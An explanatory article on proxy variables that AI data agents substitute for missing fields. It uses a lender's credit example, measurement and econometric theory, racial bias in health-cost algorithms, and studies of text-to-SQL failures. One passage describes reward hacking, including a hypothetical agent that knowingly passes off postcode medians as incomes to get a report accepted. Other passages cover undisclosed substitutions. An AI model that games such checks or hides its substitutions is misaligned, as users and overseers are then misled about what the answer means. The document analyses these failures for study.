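# Proxy variables chosen by AI agents in tool use and data queries

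## What a proxy variable is and how an agent comes to use one

A proxy variable is a recorded quantity used in place of one that was not, or could not be, recorded. Economists use output per head as a proxy for a country's standard of living, and climate scientists use the width of tree rings as a proxy for the weather of past centuries. Researchers usually choose proxies deliberately, disclose them in their publications and expect others to question them. AI agents now also use proxies when they answer questions from databases, and the person who asked may never find out.

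An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as database queries and reading their results before it answers. Companies use agents so that staff can ask questions about company data in ordinary English. Problems arise when the data do not include what staff are asking about.

### From the question to the answer

The model inside an agent cannot query a database itself, so a program around it runs the queries. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes the process. The developer gives the model a description of each tool and the inputs it accepts. The model emits a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and named arguments. The program runs the request and adds the output to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. The model receives the tool's description and the returned result, but never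 the tool's code. If neither the description nor the result explains how the data in a field was collected or what the field leaves out, the model must find that out elsewhere or guess.

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions from some 70,000 internal datasets. The agent interprets the question, looks for suitable tables, and inspects the schema (the list of tables and fields, with their types and sometimes descriptions). It then writes and runs queries in SQL, the standard database language, and writes up what it found. If an intermediate result looks wrong, for instance because a bad join between tables returned zero rows, the agent investigates and tries again.

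Suppose a lender has given an agent access to its customer database, and a manager asks, "Which customers can afford a higher credit limit?" The *customers* table holds each customer's postcode and current limit. The marketing department once bought a second table, *area_income*, which holds the median income of every postcode. No table holds a customer's own income.

The agent first has to turn "can afford" into something a database can compute. Income is the obvious candidate, although rent, debts and dependants matter too, so the question has already narrowed a little. Then the agent inspects the schema. It finds no income field, but it does find *median_income*, and it finds that both tables have a postcode. This is where the substitution enters. The query might read:

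```sql
SELECT c.customer_id, a.median_income AS income
FROM customers c
JOIN area_income a ON c.postcode = a.postcode
WHERE a.median_income > 50000
  AND c.credit_limit < 5000;
```

The query returns, say, 412 rows. Two customers in the same postcode with the same limit get the same result, even if one earns far more than the other. The agent also chose the £50,000 figure. But the query didn't fail or come back empty, so the agent has no prompt to try again, and it reports, "412 customers can afford a higher credit limit."

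The substitution can become hidden at more than one point on the way to that sentence. In this query, *AS income* relabels the postcode's median, so anyone who sees only the result table sees a column of incomes. The agent can also leave the substitution out when it summarises its work in prose. Or it may notice a problem early and not return to it. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, told an agent to list the questions it needed to ask the user before it wrote any SQL. On one test set it planned 4.1 questions on average and asked 3.3. After a few replies, or more evidence from the database, it went ahead with the query and dropped the remaining questions without having judged them irrelevant. The lender's agent could note "no income field" at the schema step and lose the note in the same way.

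The query is still in the trace, the stored record of the agent's steps, tool calls and results, but a manager who reads one sentence of prose has little reason to open it. The database cannot detect the problem either. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, separates the checks that a data system can perform, such as whether a query was valid and its result complete, from the question of whether the query represents what the user needed. That question relates a formal operation to an informal wish, and Zhang argues that no mechanism inside the data system can settle it. The database received only the SQL, so it can confirm only that the 412 rows are a correct answer to the SQL.

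### Target concepts, operationalizations and proxies

The vocabulary of proxies comes largely from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from things like income, education and occupation. The simplest method is to use income alone as a proxy. If *s* is a person's status and *i* is their income, a researcher who does this assumes that *s* = *i*, and usually also that the income figure contains no error. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should state and test such assumptions before they use the measurements.

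The lender's SQL query depends on two unstated assumptions of this sort. The first is that a customer with a high enough income can afford more credit, and the second is that a customer's income equals the median income in the customer's postcode.

The *target concept* is what the user wants to know about, whether or not the data record it. Here it is the ability to afford more credit. A target concept can be hard to observe, like social status, or it can be an observable fact missing from this database, like a customer's income. The difference matters in practice because someone could obtain the income data. An *operationalization* translates a concept into a computation on recorded fields. Every answer from a database involves one; even "how many customers do we have?" needs a rule about closed accounts. A *proxy* is a recorded field used in place of a target concept that the data do not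 record. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats proxies as a special case of measurement models, and gives the example of an employer who uses past salary as a proxy for the quality of an employee.

An agent can operationalize a concept badly without using a proxy. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) collected queries that ran successfully but did not compute the concept in the request. When asked for "unusually large withdrawals", the agent selected every withdrawal above 10,000, which used the right field but an arbitrary cut-off. But when asked for the "most demanding job titles", the same agent ranked titles by their number of postings, a poor proxy for how much a job requires.

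An *agent-chosen proxy* is one that the agent selects during the task, rather than one that the user or the system's designer specified. The same field can be either. Suppose the lender had written in its credit manual that the postcode median counts as income for a first screening, and the agent followed that rule. The query would be identical, but the lender would have chosen the proxy, and someone there would be responsible for it.

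Recorded cases resemble the invented one. In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several models a medical database and asked how many serious allergies a certain patient had. The allergies table had codes and descriptions but no severity field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the question as answerable and counted the allergies whose description contained the word "serious" or "severe". That count would have missed a potentially fatal allergy entered only as "allergy to peanuts". GPT-5.4 acknowledged that there was no severity field, then counted all the patient's allergies as the closest interpretation. ChatGLM-5.1 replied that the number could not be determined and wrote no query. How often models respond in each of these ways is a separate question.

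### Faults that resemble an agent-chosen proxy

People confuse using a proxy with several other faults that also produce a confident answer the data do not support. Each takes a different check to catch.

A hallucinated field is one that does not exist. If the lender's agent had queried *customers.annual_income*, the database would have returned an error. Some interfaces are less strict, and Zhang lists invented result fields among the ways an agent's plan can fail silently. Zhang proposes checking every field against the declared ones before anything runs. The postcode median would pass that check because it exists and holds what its name suggests.

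Sometimes the right field exists and the agent uses another. OpenAI's staff complain of nearly identical tables, only some of which include logged-out users, and an agent that picks the wrong one has made a mistake. A tester can write the correct query and compare results. *SQLens* (2025), a framework for finding errors in generated queries, gives the example of a query that returned 0 where the reference query returned 26. Nobody can write a reference query for the lender's question. Permissions make the distinction between a mistake and a proxy less clear. When a user lacks access to a table, OpenAI's agent either flags this or falls back on other datasets that the user may see. From the user's position, a substitute found that way is a proxy, even though the right table exists elsewhere in the company.

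Unlike the lender's question, which has no correct answer, an ambiguous request has more than one. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) uses the example of a request for the "average rental price per day" of films. If one film rents at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days, averaging their daily prices gives $2.00, while dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50. The database has the data for both calculations. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) calls a question ambiguous if at least two non-equivalent queries answer it correctly, given the database and any supplied background knowledge, and unanswerable if no query does. In the paper's university database, "list recent courses" is ambiguous because nothing defines "recent", and a request for the administrative staff is unanswerable because the database has no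 data on staff.

Real questions can have both problems at once. "Afford" is vague, and even if the manager defined it as a limit below a fifth of annual income, the incomes would still be missing. Other cases fall between the two definitions. One example in *PremiseSQL* is a request for a user's "impactful reviews", where the database has several related indicators but no rule that ties any of them to impact.

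A proxy value differs from a fabricated one, which has no source. If an agent reports that a customer earns £58,200 and no tool returned that figure, the agent made it up. If the agent used a proxy, the figure is real but describes something else, in this case the median income for the customer's postcode. An auditor who searches the trace for the figure will find it in the *area_income* table.

Deliberate cheating, which researchers often call reward hacking, means that an agent satisfies the check on its work instead of doing the work. Suppose the lender's software rejects any report with blanks in the income column, and the agent fills the column with the same number for everyone. Using a proxy, by contrast, can be a fair attempt at the task, openly reported, and a missing field and an instruction to produce an answer are enough to explain most of the examples above. But an agent can also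 use a proxy to cheat, for example if it notes in its recorded reasoning that postcode medians cannot answer the question and then presents them as customers' incomes to get the report accepted.

### Whether the proxy is sound and whether the user was told

It is easy to confuse whether an agent-chosen proxy measures the target concept well enough for the purpose at hand, which is a statistical question, with whether the agent told the user about the substitution. The two are independent, so an agent can disclose a poor proxy or use a good one without telling the user.

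To see all four combinations, suppose the lender also runs its customers' current accounts, so the agent could use a year of salary deposits in place of income. Salary deposits are still a proxy, and they miss anyone whose employer pays into another bank, but they at least describe individual customers.

| | The agent tells the manager | The agent does not tell the manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound proxy** (a year of salary deposits) | "We hold no incomes, so I used average salary deposits." The manager can use the list and check separately on customers whose pay goes elsewhere. | "412 customers can afford a higher limit." The list is roughly right, but the manager cannot tell why, or for whom it fails. |
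| **Unsound proxy** (the postcode median) | "We hold no incomes, so I used the median for each postcode." The manager can discard the list or collect incomes. | "412 customers can afford a higher limit." The list is unreliable and looks fine. |

In the right-hand column, the manager reads the same sentence in both cases. Disclosure matters even when the proxy is good, mainly because the user cannot otherwise tell a good proxy from a bad one. An undisclosed bad proxy causes a silent error, which is a plausible but wrong output with no sign that anything failed.

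Li and colleagues make a similar distinction for questions that need clarification. They call a correct answer an "ungrounded success" if the agent did not ask the user every question it needed to. They object to such answers because the same behaviour could fail if the user had meant something slightly different. Execution accuracy, the usual score for these systems, is the share of generated queries that return the same result as a reference query, so it counts ungrounded successes as correct. On one of their test sets, an agent that could question a simulated user got 74.3% of its answers right but raised, on average, only 2.6 of the 3.6 points that needed clarifying.

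Agents also differ in how much they disclose. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts their responses to an incomplete request into asking the user, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no recognition of a gap. Stated assumptions also vary in usefulness. When Xu and colleagues put the film question to four models, all four averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice, and only one also supplied the other calculation.

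Where the disclosure appears also matters. In the allergy test, GPT-5.4 put its disclosure in a field called *reason*, next to the SQL. A program that ran the SQL and displayed only the count would have shown a doctor the number without the disclosure. OpenAI's agent summarizes its assumptions beside each answer, which is closer to what the lender's manager needs, provided the summary names both the missing field and its replacement. "Based on income data" would be true of the postcode query, but the manager couldn't tell from it that one field had been substituted for another.

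### The other meaning of "proxy"

So far, "proxy" has meant a substitute for the target concept. In writing about discrimination, it usually means a substitute for a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes proxy discrimination as the use of a seemingly neutral feature in a predictive model as a stand-in for such a characteristic. It notes that in the United States the term once referred to people choosing a stand-in because of its link to a protected group, and that concern has since spread to models that pick up the link unintentionally.

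Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes the two meanings with an example from parole. A parole board wants to predict who will reoffend but has data only on who was convicted again. Tschantz accepts that this substitution could be called "proxying" but sets it aside, because his subject is the prisoner's postcode as a stand-in for race. He asks how accurately such a stand-in could recreate the protected characteristic (its "capacity") and whether it actually influences the prediction (its "use").

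The lender's postcode field is a proxy in both senses. The agent picked it to stand for income. Where neighbourhoods are racially segregated, it also carries information about race, and the query uses it to determine who appears on the list. It then has both capacity and use in Tschantz's terms, although neither the request nor the SQL mentions race. Its legal status depends on more than the correlation. But an agent that reports "we hold no incomes, so I used the median for each postcode" discloses only the substitution for income, leaving the manager to work out the connection with race.

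## When a proxy measures what was asked

Health researchers often know where patients live but not what they earn, so they have long used neighbourhood income in place of household income, much as the lender's agent did. *On the validity of area-based income measures to proxy household income* (Hanley and Morgan, 2008) compares the two for 1.36 million households in British Columbia. Hanley and Morgan sorted the households into tenths by household income from tax records, then again by the average income of the small census area. Only 15% landed in the same tenth both times, and 37% came within one tenth. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures put the households in the same order.

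Davis, Banack and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood*, found similarly poor agreement among 21,560 Canadians with colorectal cancer. Neighbourhood income put 21% to 37% of people in the correct fifth of household income, depending on the fifth, compared with about 20% for random guessing. Of the 4,235 people in the richest fifth of neighbourhoods, 445 had household incomes in the poorest fifth. The lender's list of 412 customers probably includes some people like them.

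### Four conditions

Whether a correlation of 0.32 is good enough depends on the use. Econometricians have worked out the conditions a proxy must meet to replace a missing variable in a regression, an equation that explains one variable using others. *Como medir o invisível?* (Vianna and Rangel, 2026), a teaching paper in Portuguese, uses pizza orders near the Pentagon as a proxy for geopolitical tension, which nobody can observe directly.

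The same equations fit the lender. Let *Y* be the amount by which a customer falls behind on repayments after a limit increase, *C* the customer's income, *X* the customer's age, and *U* everything else that affects repayment:

*Y* = *α* + *βX* + *γC* + *U*

The lender has no *C*, but it has *P*, the postcode median. Income relates to the recorded fields as follows, where *V* is the part that neither field predicts:

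*C* = *a* + *bP* + *dX* + *V*

| Condition | Formula | What it means for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | *b* ≠ 0, and preferably large | Among customers of the same age, those in richer postcodes tend to earn more. |
| No remaining information in the other variables | *d* = 0 | Once the lender knows the postcode median, a customer's age gives no further clue to income. |
| No separate path to the outcome | *E*(*U* given *X* and *P*) = 0 | Postcodes have no link to arrears except through income. High rents in rich postcodes would break this condition. |
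| Stability | *a*, *b* and *d* stay roughly constant | A postcode median means the same thing this year as it did when the lender bought the table. |

Substituting the second equation into the first shows that, in a regression of *Y* on *X* and *P*, the coefficient on *P* is *γb* and the coefficient on age is *β* + *γd*. The conditions matter because if *b* is close to zero, income will look unimportant even if it has a large effect, and if *d* is not zero, part of the effect of income will look like an effect of age.

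The postcode median almost certainly fails the second condition, since a 50-year-old and a 20-year-old on the same street rarely have the same expected income. But the lender cannot estimate *d* from its own database, which would require the incomes it lacks. Vianna and Rangel conclude that researchers have to defend all four conditions with theory and knowledge of how the world works. A language model could attempt such a defence, and might even be able to cite the Canadian findings, but it has little reason to try when the field is called *median_income*.

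The agent's query sorted customers into those above a cut-off and those below it, rather than estimating a regression. Relevance determines how many customers are sorted correctly, and the second condition determines how the errors are distributed among them. If *X* is membership of some group instead of age, and *d* is not zero, two customers from the same postcode but different groups have different expected incomes, yet a single cut-off treats them the same.

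### Random error

The simplest kind of error is noise. Suppose that *P* = *C* + *e*, where *e* is random and unrelated to income or anything else. A regression of *Y* on *P* alone then gives, in place of the true slope *γ*,

*γ* × Var(*C*) / (Var(*C*) + Var(*e*))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise varies as much as income does, the fraction is one half, and income appears to matter half as much as it really does. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. It weakens a relationship without reversing it.

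Neighbourhood medians do not fit the formula exactly, because they vary less than household incomes, whereas a noisy copy of those incomes would vary more. But neighbourhood income still understates the differences between rich and poor when researchers sort people into bands, because every band of neighbourhoods mixes rich and poor households. Davis and colleagues found that patients in the poorest fifth by household income were 1.46 times as likely to die within five years as those in the richest fifth. Grouping patients by neighbourhood income gave a ratio of only 1.18. In Hanley and Morgan's regressions, households in the fifth decile of household income, counting from the poorest, spent C$379 less on prescription drugs than those in the top decile. With area income, the gap was C$77.

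In a list of customers, random error puts some people who can afford more credit below the cut-off and some who cannot above it. This makes the list less accurate for everyone, but about equally so for two groups with similar incomes and similar amounts of random error.

### Error that differs between groups

The following numbers are invented. The lender has 200 customers in each of two groups, A and B, and 100 in each group can afford the higher limit. The agent selects everyone who lives in a high-income postcode.

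| | Able, selected | Able, missed | Unable, selected | Unable, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| All customers | 140 | 60 | 80 | 120 |

The rule selects 140 of the 200 customers who can afford the limit and 80 of the 200 who can't. The correlation between living in a high-income postcode and being able to afford the limit is about 0.30, close to what Hanley and Morgan measured for real incomes. But among customers who can afford the limit, the rule selects 90% of those in group A and only 50% of those in group B. Overall, it selects 75% of group A and 35% of group B, and the ratio of two groups' selection rates is a common measure of discrimination.

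Several reasonable checks would miss the problem. The rule misclassifies 70 customers in each group, so its accuracy is 65% in both. The correlation is also similar, at 0.35 in A and 0.31 in B. A manager who checked only the names on the list would think the rule worked better for group B, where 50 of the 70 selected customers (71%) can afford the limit, against 90 of 150 (60%) in group A. But most of the errors in group A are offers to customers who cannot afford the limit, while most in group B are customers who can afford it but get no offer.

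Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, recommend looking at a proxy's "error profile", the rates of each type of error in each group. They point out that an overall error rate of 10% is compatible with 97% accuracy for one group and 65% for another. In the lender's case, even accuracy by group would not be enough, and someone would have to count the missed customers separately by looking at people who are not on the list. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined an AI label for remote jobs in LinkedIn postings. Of the postings the label flagged, 95% were in fact remote, but it missed 55% of the remote postings.

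The second condition also fails in the invented table. Customers in group B are more likely to be able to afford the limit, both in high-income postcodes (71% against 60%) and in the other postcodes (38% against 20%). The proxy therefore understates group B's ability to afford it.

### Health costs in place of health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes this pattern on a very large scale in American health care. The study examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to find patients who needed extra care. At the hospital studied, patients with risk scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a care program with dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and doctors reviewed everyone above the 55th percentile. The developers wanted to predict health needs, but they had trained the algorithm to predict the next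 year's medical costs.

The researchers had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm's scores predicted costs similarly for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 over the following year and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this difference to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, to how doctors treat Black patients, and to how much those patients trust doctors. Scores that predicted costs accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

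To measure the consequences, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the line. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. In practice, doctors' judgement had corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those actually enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the scores alone.

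The algorithm did not use race as an input, but leaving it out could not help much because the bias was in the target. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) later found that biased targets do more harm in datasets whose other fields strongly predict group membership. Changing the target did help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different targets. Among the highest-risk 3% of patients, the Black share was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. All three models predicted one another's targets reasonably well, so a developer could not have used overall performance to choose between them.

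The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. On 25 October 2019, Government Technology reported, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose product Impact Pro the study had examined. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They objected that historic spending favours White patients, who have had better access to care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

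More data would not necessarily have fixed the problem. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used a synthetic version of the same dataset to train two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, whatever the size of the programme. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so including it made the larger model's predictions a worse guide to medical need. Extra inputs generally help when a proxy's errors are random noise. But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the errors are systematic, an input can do harm if its correlations with the proxy and with the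 true target have opposite signs, given the other inputs. An agent could easily make this mistake by joining more tables to improve its proxy.

### Correcting for known errors

If the lender verified the incomes of a sample of customers, it could estimate the proxy's error rates and correct for them. Let *r* be the share of able customers that the rule selects, *f* the share of unable customers that it selects, and *q* the share of all customers that it selects. The true share of able customers is then

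(*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the invented example, *r* is 0.7, *f* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.55, so the formula gives the correct value, 0.5. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this correction, named after Rogan and Gladen, for an AI system that labels platform content. The paper notes that the correction removes the bias exactly when the error rates are known.

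The formula needs the right error rates, however. With the pooled rates, it puts the share of customers who can afford more credit at 117% in group A and minus 17% in group B. With each group's own rates, it gives 50% for both. Even a perfect correction gives the lender only this share, but the manager had asked for the names of those customers.

Davis and colleagues corrected their mortality figures similarly. They knew how likely a person in each neighbourhood income fifth was to belong to each household income fifth, so they randomly reassigned patients according to those probabilities and repeated this 10,000 times. The ratio rose from 1.18 to 1.42, close to the 1.46 they had found with household incomes. The test was favourable because the probabilities came from the same patients. A lender could expect a worse result if it applied probabilities from these Canadian cancer patients to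 its own customers.

### Surrogate endpoints

A trial might need ten years to show whether a drug prevents deaths, so medical researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, and call it a surrogate endpoint.

A surrogate can correlate strongly with the outcome and still mislead about a treatment's effect, because the treatment may also affect the outcome in ways that bypass the surrogate. People with lower blood pressure may live longer on average, but a drug trial has to establish whether people live longer when that particular drug lowers their blood pressure. Suppose the drug prevents ten deaths per thousand patients by lowering blood pressure but causes fifteen by damaging the heart. Blood pressure improves, but five more patients per thousand die.

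The postcode median would be a poor surrogate for income when measuring the effect of an intervention. If the lender paid for a training course and used the medians to check whether customers' incomes had risen, the medians would barely move, even if every participant got a large pay rise. If the lender instead helped customers move to richer districts, their medians would jump even if nobody earned more. Both results are compatible with a correlation of 0.32, because that correlation describes differences between people, not the effects of an intervention.

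Researchers can test a surrogate by checking whether the effects of past experiments on it matched their effects on the real outcome. If no single surrogate is good enough, they sometimes combine several into an index.

### When a company checks its proxies

Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, describe a software package that Meta uses to decide whether a proxy is fit for use. It works through four levels:

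- *Representativity*: whether the cases with known outcomes resemble the population, or can be reweighted to resemble it.
- *Unit*: whether the proxy tracks the outcome for individual cases.
- *Estimate*: whether the proxy gives the same average, total or effect as the real outcome.
- *Domain*: whether the relationship holds from one experiment, period or market to another.

Most failures have a matching correction. If the proxy ranks individuals poorly, though, the only remedy is a different proxy.

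One of the corrections, prediction-powered inference, takes the proxy's average over everyone and adjusts it by the average error found in a checked sample. Suppose the median incomes of the lender's customers' postcodes average £34,000. In a representative sample of 400 customers with verified incomes, the postcode medians average £35,000 and the verified incomes average £31,000, so the proxy is £4,000 too high on average. Subtracting this error from £34,000 gives a corrected average income of £30,000.

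Darmon and colleagues prove that such a correction can make an estimate worse, because a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of the bias and the correction adds that imprecision to the result. The correction reduces the expected squared error only if the bias is larger than *σ*/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size and *σ* is the standard deviation of the individual differences between outcome and proxy. If *σ* is £20,000, the threshold for 400 customers is £1,000, and the £4,000 correction is well worth making. With only 16 customers, the threshold would be £5,000, and the lender would do better to use the uncorrected average.

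The paper reports six applications at Meta, with figures altered slightly for confidentiality. In one, a risk team wanted to know how product changes affected customer nonpayment, which takes at least 60 days to become clear. The team had a model that predicted nonpayment immediately. The predictions were too imprecise for individual cases, but across 22 past experiments the predicted effects tracked the real ones closely and had the right direction in 23 of 27 comparisons. Meta now uses the predictions to decide whether a change helps or harms, and waits for the real outcome when it needs to know the size of the effect. The lender's problem is harder because the manager wants to know about individual customers, so prediction errors can't cancel out as they do in an average.

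In two applications, every candidate failed. One team wanted to know how common scams were on a messaging platform. Experts had reviewed about 42,000 accounts, but these came from a queue full of already flagged accounts. Scams made up 31.9% of the sample and, after reweighting, an estimated 3.0% of the population. One proxy, a larger-scale human review, had agreed well with the experts on the original sample, but after reweighting it caught only 17.3% of scams. Two language-model classifiers caught about 30% each. Prediction-powered inference on the unrepresentative sample would have put the scam rate at 10.7%, more than three times the reweighted estimate. The team rejected all three proxies and set out to build a combined one. In the other application, the checks stopped Meta from training a personalization model on a biased measure of ad quality.

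These are a company's accounts of its own software, and the checks show statistical agreement but not a causal mechanism. The checks are still much more than an agent can do in the middle of a task. Checking a proxy's quality requires some cases where both the proxy and the real outcome are known, and the lender's database has none. Someone would have to collect incomes from a sample of customers, for instance in an audit, before the agent could know how well its proxy worked.

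### The case for proxies

Refusing to use proxies has drawbacks too. Vianna and Rangel point out that leaving an unobserved variable out of a regression distorts the estimates for everything related to it, so an imperfect proxy is often better than none. At Meta, some responses to ads, such as purchases, took up to 21 days to appear, but teams wanted results from their experiments within seven. They used to ignore the slower responses, and some of the changes they released did damage as a result. Meta now uses a validated proxy in about 7,000 experiments a year.

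The remedy that Obermeyer and colleagues found, a count of chronic conditions, was also a proxy, but it is closer to a person's health than a hospital bill is. Some proxies for income are also closer than others. In a Montreal study, *Comparison of indicators of material circumstances*, an index of home values put 38% of participants in the same category as their reported household income, compared with 30% for census-area income.

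A proxy that is poor for one question can be good for another. Despite their results, Hanley and Morgan recommend area income for studying large differences in income or the places where people live, and suggest it may reflect long-run income better than a single year's tax return. If the manager had asked which districts might need a branch with debt advice, *area_income* would have been a sensible table to query.

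## Concepts the database does not record

The lender could fill the gap in its data by asking customers for payslips, but collecting more data can't fill every gap. If the manager asked which customers are "risky", no document would contain the answer, because someone first has to decide whether "risky" means likely to miss a payment or likely to cost the lender a lot of money. Even an agent that reads the schema correctly has no basis for that decision.

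### What a schema leaves out

An agent can usually find the field that holds a loan's size from the schema, but it can rarely work out from the schema alone how to calculate an adjective such as "risky", "demanding" or "reportable". Calling loans risky requires a benchmark, since a default rate that is high for a mortgage lender might be low for a payday lender. Calling a job demanding requires a view of what makes work hard. Deciding whether something is reportable requires the regulator's rule, which is probably in a document outside the database.

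Mahmud and Kandogan point out that human analysts routinely draw on knowledge the database does not record, including company policy and the agreed definitions of metrics, whereas an agent often has only the schema, the data and a little metadata. A query still needs a field and usually a number, so the agent uses a substitute, such as a field with a related name, a count of rows or a round-number cut-off, and the database runs the query without an error.

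Economists have a similar problem with concepts like trust and institutional quality. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) observes that AI has made it easy to generate candidate measures of a concept, but the theory and domain knowledge needed to say what one is trying to measure remain scarce. An agent could write ten definitions of a risky customer in a minute, all compatible with the lender's schema.

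### A study of 236 requests

To see how often agents get this wrong, Mahmud and Kandogan wrote 250 requests of the sort that analysts receive and kept the 236 that were executable. The finance requests used data from BIRD, a public benchmark of databases and questions. The public safety requests used New York City's records of vehicle collisions, and the human resources requests used data that a company had anonymized. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. It received the schema, field descriptions, summary statistics and sample values, but no guidance about the domain.

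The researchers then read every query and its result. They counted a query as a failure if it ran successfully but reflected a different interpretation from the one in the request, and found that 153 of the 236 queries (65%) failed.

They repeated the exercise on questions written by other people. The agent failed on 19 of 31 financial questions (61%) from a smaller BIRD set. They also tested it on 145 questions that BIRD's creators had labelled "challenging", spread over 11 databases. Fifteen were excluded because of time-outs or because the agent produced no working SQL, and the agent failed on 88 of the remaining 130 (68%).

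Mahmud and Kandogan sorted the 153 failures from the main study into five classes, with one class per query:

| Class | Share | Request | What the agent computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative grounding | 28% | "severe collisions" | `injured >= 10` |
| Process-level reasoning | 26% | "sustained negative balance" | `balance < 0` |
| Policy grounding | 19% | "reportable transactions" | `amount > 50000` |
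| Role confusion | 14% | "most demanding job titles" | `ORDER BY COUNT(*)` |
| Quantitative reasoning | 13% | "total amount paid back" | `amount + payments * duration` |

In the comparative class, the agent picks a cut-off without checking what is normal in the data. Ten injuries may well be severe, but the agent had no basis for choosing that number.

In a process failure, the agent reduces something that happens over time to a single row. For example, the filter `balance < 0` matches both an account that dipped below zero for one afternoon and one that has been overdrawn since March.

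Most of the quantitative failures are arithmetic errors. Suppose a customer borrows £12,000 and repays £1,100 a month for a year. The customer repays £13,200 in total, but the formula in the table adds the original loan and gives £25,200. In another case, the user wanted the intersections with the highest fatality rate, but the agent ranked them by total deaths, which favours busy intersections.

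### Which of the failures are proxies

Most of the 153 failures are not proxies in the strict sense of a field that stands in for something unrecorded. The agent that looked for severe collisions used a sensible field with an arbitrary number. The overdraft history was in the database, and so were the figures needed for a fatality rate. In these cases a better query on the same data would have fixed the problem. (Process failures would be an exception in a database that stores only today's balance, because a single negative figure would then have to stand for a history that nobody kept.)

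Mahmud and Kandogan use the term "role confusion" for giving a field a role in a calculation that it cannot fill, such as using counts and activity frequencies as proxies for importance, influence, risk or complexity. The number of advertisements for a job mainly reflects how many people employers want to hire. Using it to rank the most demanding jobs would put "cashier" near the top if a supermarket chain were looking for 300 cashiers, and "neurosurgeon" at the bottom if a hospital were looking for one.

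Policy grounding is harder to classify. If the law requires banks to report every transaction above a certain sum, the agent that wrote `amount > 50000` used the right field and guessed the threshold. But many reporting rules also depend on who is paying and why. Under those rules, the amount is a proxy for a legal status that no field records.

These shares equal about 21 queries for role confusion and 29 for policy grounding. Strict proxies therefore make up roughly 9% of the 236 requests, or 21% if every policy failure also counts as a proxy. These figures may be low because each query was assigned to only one class. The lender's query would count once, although it both treats an area's median income as a person's income and invents a £50,000 cut-off.

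### How much weight the study can bear

The failure rate depends on the researchers' judgement of what each request meant, and the paper does not measure how often two judges would agree. Other work suggests that they often would not. Xu and colleagues gave two models the same evidence about failed benchmark questions, and the models chose the same cause of failure for 53% of the questions. Two of the human authors also reviewed 307 test items that had passed automatic checks and whose wording was supposed to leave a choice open. They rejected 75, mostly because the wording or ordinary convention already settled the choice.

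Mahmud and Kandogan chose requests to study concepts that are hard to compute, so 65% is not an estimate for everyday questions such as last month's sales. The BIRD checks reduce this problem because other people wrote those questions, although one of the two sets contained only hard ones.

Some of the study's preferred queries are also open to dispute. For "unusually large withdrawals", the study's query returns anything more than two standard deviations above the average. With nine withdrawals of £100 and one of £10,000, this rule picks out the large one. If one of the £100 withdrawals were £10,000 instead, the rule would return nothing, because two large values raise the average and the spread so much that neither exceeds the cut-off. The rule also compares each withdrawal with everyone's, but a bank looking for fraud might prefer to compare it with the same customer's past withdrawals.

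The remedy for "most demanding job titles" is to rank jobs by the qualifications they require, but this is another proxy. It would put care work near the bottom because it often requires no degree, even though it is exhausting. The study calculates the fatality rate by dividing deaths by collisions. A traffic engineer might want deaths per vehicle passing through, which cannot be calculated from a table of collisions.

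Benchmark answers also depend on conventions. BIRD's reference query for "Who is the tallest superhero?" returns one hero, although two tie for first place. Xu and colleagues found 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings that gave different answers. When they accepted either reading, the accuracy of four models rose from 25% to 57%.

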